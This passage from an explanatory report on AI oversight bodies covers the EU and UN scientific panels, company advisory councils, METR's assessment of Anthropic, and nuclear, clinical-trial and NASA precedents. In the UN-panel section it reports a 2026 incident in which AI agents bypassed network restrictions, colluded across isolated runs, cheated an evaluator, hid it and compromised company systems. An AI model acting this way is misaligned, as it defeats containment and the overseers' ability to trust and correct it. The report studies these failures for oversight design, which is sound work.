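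The panel has less protection from the Commission itself. The Commission appoints the members and, on the panel's recommendation, the chair (the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh). The AI Office helps to run the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members receive pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they apparently receive none for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

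### From a suspicion to a qualified alert

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the panel to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, the panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a classification that places extra duties on the model's provider.

If a few members suspect that a newly released model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, they can start preparing an alert without anyone's permission, but they will probably want to see the company's test results. Only a rapporteur, the member who leads a task, can request them. The Commission decides whether to appoint a rapporteur, and a third of the panel (20 of the 60 members) must authorise the request. The rapporteur must show that the panel cannot do the task without the information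 and is asking for no more than it needs.

The AI Office then has two weeks to assess whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must tell the panel why. If it agrees, it may prepare a request for the Commission to send to the company.

Most of the panel will not see the company's reply, because the AI Office gives access only to the rapporteur and the contributors (normally two contributors), and only for a limited time. It can withhold the material even from them if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk. But an alert needs 31 votes, a majority of all the members. At least 28 of those votes must come from people who have not seen the material and have to trust the three colleagues who have. Confidentiality rules may also limit what the three can tell the others.

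Detailed test results for a dangerous model could help someone misuse it, which is a good reason to keep them secret. But secrecy also removes much of the benefit of having 60 members on the panel, because if the three members who read the results misunderstand them, the other 57 have little chance of noticing.

The panel has other ways to gather evidence. If at least three members want a hearing with outside groups, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one, and its conclusions must be public. The Commission can also appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, and may decide to give that member access to the model itself, not only to documents about it. That sort of access seemed to matter a great deal in the blind audit described earlier.

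The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert once it is complete. If the Office first asks for more information, the two weeks start later. It can then demand documents, evaluate the model, or request measures up to and including withdrawing the model from the market. It can also close the alert without acting, and the regulation does not require it to explain why, although it must give reasons when it refuses a request for information.

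An earlier draft of the regulation required more than a simple majority to send an alert. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) objected that this was unnecessary because an alert does not oblige the AI Office to act. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also wanted the secretariat to publish alerts with company and model names removed, and the AI Office to publish a summary of what it decided. The final regulation requires only a simple majority but includes neither publication duty.

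A majority could still be hard to reach when the danger is specialised. If eight members know enough biology to recognise a serious risk, they have to persuade enough of the 23 who don't. Requiring a majority protects companies from the mistakes of a small faction, but it also prevents the people best able to detect a fault from formally reporting it on their own.

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

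The first urgent business of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came from a series of security failures. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions. They communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel's paper on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no human directed the individual steps.

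On 9 October the EU panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves.

The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

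This is the clearest sign so far, though a limited one, that the EU panel has had some effect. The AI Office initiated these requests itself, so they did not test whether it would agree to one initiated by the panel. The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel, and any competent regulator would probably have asked how many incidents there were.

A company asked to report "all instances" can also report only the breaches it has noticed, and at OpenAI the agents had tried to conceal some of what they did. The AI Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, which gives companies a reason not to lie but doesn't help them find breaches their monitoring missed. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three policy groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties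 rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and computing power.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported uncertainty over whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. If it does not, the AI Office might have no power to act even if the panel correctly identified the danger.

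On 23 November, almost six months after its members were appointed, the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and invited them to suggest topics. They spent the afternoon working out the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The Commission mentioned no qualified alert in its account of that meeting or of the panel's work since October, but the panel may still have sent one. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but it does not have to publish alerts. The panel could therefore send an alert and the AI Office could close it without the public learning of either step.

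### What the UN panel can add

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no regulator to alert. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, from more than 2,600 applicants. The panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It can also write shorter briefs on subjects it chooses, but cannot set rules or prescribe policy, according to its *FAQ*.

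The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its first output, a preliminary report, that current safeguards could not keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It published the report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance, and plans a full report for 2027.

Its first brief, on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, followed on 21 September. The panel drew on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR (an independent organisation that evaluates AI models) and wider research, and added its own interpretation. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the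 ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

The panel gave two explanations of what went wrong, and they need different evidence. The first is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, which an investigator can establish from records of how the systems were set up. The second, more worrying explanation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety instructions. A panel working from other people's accounts is poorly placed to settle why the agents behaved as they did. The brief is suitably cautious about the future. It does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

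According to the brief, AI failures can cross borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This is an argument for having a panel of this kind, which could combine information from many of them. But the panel has no right to receive incident reports, so it can use only what companies and investigators choose to release.

The panel also works much faster than the panels in other fields on which it was modelled. Reports by the UN's climate panel take six to seven years, partly because governments and outside scientists review the drafts, whereas the AI panel published its brief within about two months of the incident. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Favouring speed is probably right for a fast-moving technology, since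 a careful report on the AI models of 2026 would be of little use in 2032, but governments should expect more mistakes.

### Who pays, and who has to say so

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between independence from industry and independence from states. The rules of the EU and UN panels protect them in nearly opposite ways. The EU panel may not include anyone who works for an AI provider, but the AI Office controls much of the panel's procedure. The UN panel does not need UN approval for its findings, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies.

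That gap partly results from a political compromise. Governments largely agreed that the UN panel should be independent of big technology companies, but they disagreed about whether it should be independent of governments. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, and richer countries opposed this. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented the developing countries in these talks. The governments settled on a vague resolution that left the panel's rules of procedure undefined. In the climate panel, by contrast, a body of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest.

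Members of the UN panel must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. In July, Tucker and colleagues objected that the preliminary report contained no individual declarations. The report named the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which they describe as rooted in technology wealth) but not the amounts or conditions. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture, but said readers had no way to check.

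They found a similar problem in the panel's evidence. The report warned that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do relied heavily on figures from developers and people close to them. It also presented a broad consensus, adding only that "no member endorses every point". Readers cannot tell whether one member or 19 objected to a finding, which should affect how much confidence they have in it.

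Tucker and colleagues also have interests in the matter. Dignum served on the earlier UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published their article has received money from the Omidyar Network. They and the website disclosed both facts, and they were asking the panel to make the same kind of disclosure.

The dispute sharpened four days after the September brief, when Ahmed (2026) published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems the panel assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

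A tie to a company's funder is less direct than a payment from the company, and its likely effect is less obvious. A donor with a stake in OpenAI might prefer mild findings, but the panel's brief on OpenAI was far from mild. A donor worried about catastrophic risk might welcome alarming findings. Tucker and colleagues had already noticed that the July report gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity. The match does not show that money influenced anyone, because people who have spent years studying a danger will naturally write about it.

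The UN's acknowledgement therefore establishes that a problem with interests existed, but not that it changed a finding. Individual declarations would help readers judge whether it did. Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, is also a member of the EU panel, so the EU publishes a declaration of interests for him. That declaration is a starting point for assessing his independence.

### How much six months can show

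A lack of alerts from the EU panel would be weak evidence that it is timid or ineffective. A panel that sends two alerts a year on average, at random times, has a 37 percent chance of sending none in its first six months. Even a panel that averages six a year has a 5 percent chance. A new panel is also likely to be slower than an established one. In addition, the AI Office had already begun to question the companies about the most obvious incidents, which made an alert about them less necessary.

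The UN panel published its brief on 21 September 2026, and 18 days later the EU panel held a special meeting on the same kind of incident. The brief may not have prompted the meeting, because the Commission had its own reasons to respond to agents that had broken into outside companies. Bengio sits on both panels and also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. If all three bodies issue the same warning, governments should not count it as three independent opinions.

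The panels have a slightly better record on independence. The FDA's committee openly told the agency how worried it was, and the UN panel criticised current training methods and safeguards while world leaders were gathering in New York. These examples don't show how the panels would behave under pressure from the bodies that appoint them, because no such conflict has become public.

Detection is the condition with the least evidence. The FDA's committee has discussed hypothetical products, the UN panel has interpreted an incident that others uncovered, and the EU panel has helped write questions. None of the three is known to have found a fault in a real AI system that the company or an outside investigator had missed. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic to the EU panel's questions may provide a first test. The panel will have helped a regulator learn something new if the replies reveal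 a breach that neither company had disclosed and the Commission shows that one of the panel's questions prompted the disclosure.

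## Panels and outside reviewers at technology companies

A company that sets up its own advisory panel usually makes the product, picks the people who review it, decides what they see, and chooses whether to act on their advice. Such a panel could learn more than a government's panel, because the company already holds the information. But members who disagree with the company can often do little except resign or speak publicly.

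### OpenAI's council and the erotic chatbot

In October 2025 OpenAI announced a council of outside experts to advise it on how its products affect people's well-being. Members included psychologists, a former paediatrician and specialists in how young people use technology. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

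Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The post surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get around the age limit. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after growing deeply attached to ChatGPT, and said the company could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". By then OpenAI had made clear to the council that it would go ahead anyway.

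OpenAI had planned to launch its erotic ChatGPT feature in December 2025 and then in early 2026. At the start of March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to focus on other products. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026).

The council did not need to know how ChatGPT works internally to make these objections, because its members knew how people become attached to technology and how teenagers behave. But outsiders could not have discovered some other problems without the company's help. OpenAI's age-detection system at times mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that could have let in as many as 12 million of them. Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material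 produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

### How far the council caused the retreat

The council's advice was not enough to stop the plan in January. The Journal's detailed account of the briefing appeared after the postponement in early March, so it cannot have caused that delay. It may have contributed to the decision to shelve the feature.

OpenAI also had other reasons to retreat. Some employees questioned whether the feature fitted the company's mission, and at least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some investors saw "relatively small upside" in a product that could damage the company's reputation, and The Next Web suggests their objection may have been decisive.

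The best evidence for the council's influence is OpenAI's explanation for shelving the feature. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, the company wanted to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments, and emotional dependence had been one of the council's two main concerns. But employees had raised similar concerns, and the need for more research is also a convenient reason for dropping a product with commercial and technical problems. The council probably added to the pressure, but OpenAI might well have shelved the feature without it.

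### What leaks and company statements leave out

Most of this account depends on unnamed people who spoke to reporters. They chose what to reveal, and they may have wanted to stop the feature or to be on record as having opposed it. Details also change as other outlets repeat the story. The Next Web gives the age-detection error as about 10 percent of users, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* gives it as about 12 percent of underage users. These measures differ because an error rate for all users could consist mostly of adults mistaken for children, which would be annoying but much less dangerous than the reverse.

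Company statements have the opposite bias, because a company has good reason to publicise the advice it took. OpenAI said that individual council members helped it decide which parental controls to build first and shaped the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the earlier drafts.

The public therefore tends to learn about conflicts from leaks and about cooperation from company statements. If a council talked a company out of a bad idea before anyone announced it, the public might never learn of the council's role from either source.

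### Resigning from Axon's board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The following year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed, without a leak or a public fight, not to sell the feature.

In 2022 Axon's AI ethics board considered a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later, a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded by announcing that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader plan than the one the board had rejected. Nine board members resigned, arguing in a statement that the drones had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings.

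Axon paused the project three days after announcing it. The members published their statement the next day, but Smith already knew that some were leaving, because his notice of the pause mentioned it. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, since the earlier vote had not prevented the announcement. However, the plan had also drawn heavy public criticism, and the timing does not show how much each mattered. At least one of the nine who resigned had not voted against the smaller trial, which suggests that members also objected to the company bypassing them.

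Panel members can use resignation to influence a company only once, because they then lose their access and the company chooses their successors. Axon set up a new advisory council later in 2022. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, had helped secure a restriction in 2019 that lasted about six years. No longer on an Axon board, he told the Associated Press that he worried the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert scrutiny.

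### What Meta did not tell its Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Unlike an advisory panel, it can make binding rulings on individual posts. Its policy recommendations are only advice, although Meta has promised to answer them publicly. Meta funds the trust that pays for the board.

In 2021 Facebook's Oversight Board reviewed the company's suspension of Donald Trump. Facebook told the board about its cross-check programme, which gave posts from prominent accounts extra review before removal, only after the board asked whether it had treated Trump's account differently. The company then said that cross-check applied to only a small number of decisions. That September the Wall Street Journal, using documents from the former employee Frances Haugen, reported that the programme had covered 5.8 million users in 2020.

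The board concluded in October that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming", and the company conceded that it should not have described the programme as it had. The board had asked a good question and received an answer that sounded complete. It could not search the company's files, so it learned the programme's size from a leak.

Facebook then asked the board to review cross-check. In an opinion published in December 2022, the board accepted that a second check could be useful. Meta was attempting to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, so even 99 percent accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. But the board found that the programme mainly served Meta's business interests. Posts from users in the programme that Meta had initially judged to break its rules stayed up for more than five days on average awaiting further review.

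Meta agreed to carry out 26 of the board's 32 recommendations in full or in part. It refused to label the accounts that received this protection, saying that labels could make them targets. Without labels, the public cannot easily check who benefits from the programme.

Meta's Oversight Board has made more than 300 recommendations. By late 2025 it calculated that Meta had carried out, or was working on, about three quarters of them. This is a respectable record for a body that cannot enforce its policy advice, but the figure includes partial changes, and for some recommendations the board relies only on Meta's statement that it made the change.

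The figure also omits decisions that Meta made without consulting the board. In January 2025 the company said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and it loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board later said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. Like the FDA, a company can follow most of the advice it receives and still make some of its most important decisions without consulting its advisers.

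### METR inside Anthropic

Some AI companies now let specialist evaluators work inside the company for weeks at a time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. Anthropic wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it did.

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Each member of an eight-member council would have to work nearly 140 hours to match that effort.

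In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below two, and the private version added that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

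If the estimate is 1.97 and its standard error is, say, 0.3, the true figure has about a 46 percent chance of being above 2. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would reduce that chance. Even so, the public wording did not show how close to 2 the company thought the figure was.

Anthropic's safety policy treats rapid AI-driven progress as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

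Anyone allowed to compare the two versions could have noticed the difference in wording, but METR needed its technical skill to estimate the speed-up for itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The company's unreleased models made that explanation much less convincing.

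Interviews alone could have misled the evaluators. In informal polls, employees estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiments may lead nowhere.

### Conclusions without most of the evidence

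Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports, and METR had the right to say when a redaction affected its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its main analysis of benchmark scores, in which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can't tell from that range alone why METR settled on a figure near two.

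Redaction had mattered much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted.

Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers speed up their AI research. That is a serious reason to withhold them, because publishing them could worsen the danger METR was studying. But the details are also commercially valuable, and outsiders cannot judge how much of the secrecy is needed for safety.

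Cotra (2026) warned of this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, six weeks before the assessment came out. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Otherwise a company could hire friendly reviewers, and the public would have trouble telling them from tough ones.

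METR's record suggests that it was not inclined to favor Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. METR took no payment for the later assessment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

Some threats to METR's independence remained. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject, but the change shows that Anthropic could narrow the review. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

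A parliamentary committee also failed to obtain the evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons' business and technology committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for Anthropic in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work "hard for others to verify" but did not offer to let the committee read the material in confidence, which would have been less likely to help competitors than publishing it.

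### A part-time council and a full-time evaluator

OpenAI's council and METR had different strengths.

| | OpenAI's council | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Mental health, child development and how people use technology | Measuring the abilities and risks of AI models |
| Access | Briefings and meetings with staff | Internal data, a private risk report and staff interviews over 11 weeks |
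| Publication | The press reported its objections from leaks | METR published its conclusions, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence |
| Main finding | The planned product could harm vulnerable users | Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI |

A council of psychologists that met occasionally could not have produced METR's estimate, but skill in measuring models would not have helped METR judge whether a lonely teenager might become dependent on an erotic chatbot. More access would have helped the council mainly with factual questions, such as how often the age check failed.

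METR's clearest advantage over the council was its right to publish. Even if Anthropic hid the evidence, the public would know it had done so. By contrast, the public learned of the council's opposition only because somebody talked to a reporter. OpenAI has since adopted a similar arrangement for its own evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR and three other groups and sets rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

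The effect of METR's findings on Anthropic is less clear. Five days after METR published them, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic already had the underlying figures and had privately acknowledged in August that the speed-up might be more than twofold.

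## Which designs make a panel stronger

Anthropic could remove most of METR's evidence because METR was working under terms Anthropic had agreed to. Other fields have outside reviewers with firmer rights and much longer track records, including a committee that reviews US nuclear reactors, the committees that monitor clinical trials, and NASA's safety panel.

### A panel the nuclear regulator must consult

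The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear power plants. It has up to 15 part-time experts, who report directly to the NRC's commissioners. By law it must review every application to build or operate a commercial reactor, and the public can read its reports unless they contain classified information.

Congress wrote those rules after a regulator issued a reactor permit despite the committee's private doubts. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) describes how a group of utilities applied in 1956 to build a new type of reactor in Michigan. The committee told the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The commission issued a conditional construction permit anyway and refused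 to show the committee's report to Michigan's governor. Congress learned of the doubts from Thomas Murray, the only commissioner who voted against the permit.

The commission argued that publishing the reports would make members less candid. Congressional staff replied that experts were unlikely to change their findings just because the public could read them. Congress agreed with the staff, and in 1957 it made the committee permanent by law.

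Today NRC staff write an advanced draft of their safety evaluation before the committee issues its report. If the committee recommends changes, the staff publish a reply explaining what they will change or why they will not. The commissioners settle any remaining disagreement. The committee calculated that the NRC had fully adopted or would fully adopt about 85 percent of its recommendations from the 2023 financial year and would partly adopt the rest.

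This is better evidence of influence than the FDA's agreement rate. The staff have already written down their own view, as the FDA would in a sealed provisional decision, so if they then change the evaluation, the committee is probably the reason. But the figure comes from the committee itself, and it counts minor corrections the same as major ones.

Some of its recommendations were significant. In 1959 it would not call a novel reactor at Piqua, Ohio, safe without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to install one. In 2020 it identified several potentially serious risks in a reactor designed by NuScale, and the company's next application included changes that addressed them.

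The committee also has time and resources. In 2023 it had 12 members, a budget of $5.4 million and the equivalent of 23 full-time staff. Its subcommittee spent about 53 hours in meetings on one construction permit, for the Hermes reactor. By contrast, the West Midlands committee had less than 20 minutes for each police project at its July 2020 meeting.

However, nuclear engineers can calculate much of what a reactor will do when a pump fails, and nobody can do that for a large language model. The committee's record is therefore better evidence of whether a panel can stay independent and influence decisions than of whether it can detect problems in an AI system.

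### When the President wanted faster approvals

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires, and to limit its licensing reviews to issues that are "truly novel and noteworthy". The order could not abolish the reviews. The law still requires the committee to review new reactors and proposed safety standards, according to the NRC's web page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*.

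The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has continued to criticise the NRC's work in public. Its letter to the NRC's chairman, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), discusses an overhaul of reactor rules that the same order required. Members supported the overhaul but warned that its breadth and speed could produce contradictions, and that removing detailed requirements could create new safety weaknesses. They also questioned draft guidance that treats any reactor meeting the existing rules as having enough layers of protection. Those rules are based on experience with large water-cooled reactors, and members doubted that they would be enough for new designs. An AI panel would similarly need to ask whether tests designed for an earlier generation of models are enough for new ones.

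The committee may lose its guaranteed role. On 12 November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that narrows the committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant objections.

Congress is also considering a change to the law. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), as introduced in July, the advisory committee would review an application only if the NRC asked it to. It could propose other work but could not start that work unless the NRC requested it. The House has since passed a version of the bill. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills* describes it as giving the advisory committee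 "new flexibility to decline" reviews that do not merit its attention.

A panel that can decline a review still decides what deserves scrutiny, while one that must wait for a request can lose its role without anyone abolishing it. Bowen and colleagues want the committee to have the final say. They argue that the NRC's commissioners have narrower expertise and would rely on staff who may prefer not to have outsiders examine their work. The commissioners are also under political pressure, since the administration dismissed one of them without cause. Meserve once chaired the NRC, so he knows the system well but may also be inclined to defend it.

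### Counting deaths without knowing the cause

A data monitoring committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians that follows a clinical trial while it is running. In a typical drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug, and the company does not see the results for each group. The committee does see them, and can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is causing harm or has already been shown to work.

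Showing reviewers interim results that the sponsor has not seen reverses the usual information asymmetry. The sponsor usually appoints and pays the reviewers, but it cannot select favourable results to show them if it has not seen the results itself.

The committee normally uses stopping rules that the trial's designers wrote in advance. Without such rules, repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If a drug has no effect and the committee checks the results five times at the usual 5 percent threshold, the committee has about a 14 percent chance of seeing a "significant" difference at least once. Under one common rule, the committee recommends stopping early only for a difference so large that chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 trials. With four early checks under that rule and a final one at 5 percent, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5.4 percent.

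Stopping rules are especially useful to reviewers who do not know how a treatment works, or who wrongly think they do. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. A large US trial tested them on patients whose irregular heartbeats had responded to the drugs. In 1989 its monitoring committee recommended stopping that part of the trial because too many patients were dying. The published results showed 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as doctors expected, but the committee could see they were dangerous just by comparing deaths.

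These committees are advisory, but sponsors take them seriously. In December 2006 a monitoring committee told Pfizer that 82 patients taking its experimental cholesterol drug torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, but ended the trial the same day. If it had continued, Pfizer would have had to explain to regulators, and perhaps courts, why it ignored a written warning about deaths.

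An AI company and its panel could agree on similar rules before a launch. If OpenAI and its well-being council had agreed to delay erotic chats until the age check mistook fewer than 1 percent of minors for adults, the chats would have stayed on hold, because the actual figure was about 12 percent. The members would not have needed to know how the age check worked, but they would have had to decide what error rate was tolerable, which depends on values as well as evidence. An AI product also has no single outcome as clear as death, and a rule covers only the harms that somebody thought to measure.

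### Warnings that NASA could set aside

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* also blamed NASA's organisation, and said the board had no confidence in other corrective measures unless NASA changed how it managed safety.

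NASA already had an outside safety panel, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a 1967 fire killed three astronauts during a ground test. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Congress wanted an independent body to oversee space flight and assigned the panel to review safety studies and operations plans.

The panel had warned for years about tight budgets, ageing equipment and postponed improvements to the shuttle. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had chaired it, told Congress that he had never been so worried about shuttle safety, though not about the next flight, and that NASA's approach was "planting the seeds for future danger". By the time he testified, NASA had removed five of the panel's nine members, and it continued to fly the shuttle. Some of the removed members later told the New York Times that the agency wanted to suppress their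 criticism, while NASA said it wanted to bring in new people.

Blomberg warned of a gradual loss of safety margin, not of the foam that destroyed Columbia. NASA could accept such a warning in principle and still launch the next shuttle, because nobody had agreed how much lost margin should stop a flight. All the panel's members resigned in September 2003 after criticism of the panel. In 2005 Congress required the panel to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA, but the panel still could not halt a launch.

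### Planning for reviewers who fail

The legal scholar Johann Laux argued in a 2023 article that the people who oversee AI are not reliable enough to trust without safeguards, because they may lack competence or have incentives to ignore faults. Democracies face the same problem with politicians and officials, and respond by building distrust into their institutions. Officials serve limited terms, make important decisions collectively, give reasons, and answer to courts and the public. Laux proposed applying the same principles to AI oversight, so that the system would still work when an individual overseer failed.

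Laux draws on political theory and on evidence that human overseers make mistakes, but does not measure how much each safeguard would help. The argument suggests judging a panel's design by asking what would happen if the members were mistaken, the sponsor withheld something, or the agency disliked the advice. The table applies this test to nine features.

| Feature | Condition it mainly serves | Main cost |
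|---|---|---|
| Mandatory referral | Effect | Time spent on routine cases |
| Right to set questions | Detection and independence | Members may pursue their own interests |
| Internal access | Detection | Risk to trade secrets and security |
| Independent staff and testing | Detection and independence | Money and computing power |
| Simultaneous votes with written reasons | Independence and detection | Slower meetings |
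| Limits on financial ties | Independence | A smaller pool of experts |
| Secure terms of office | Independence | Weak members are harder to replace |
| Published dissent | Independence and detection | Interested parties can exploit disagreements |
| Comply or explain | Effect | Delay, and a risk of formulaic replies |

### Who decides what the panel reviews

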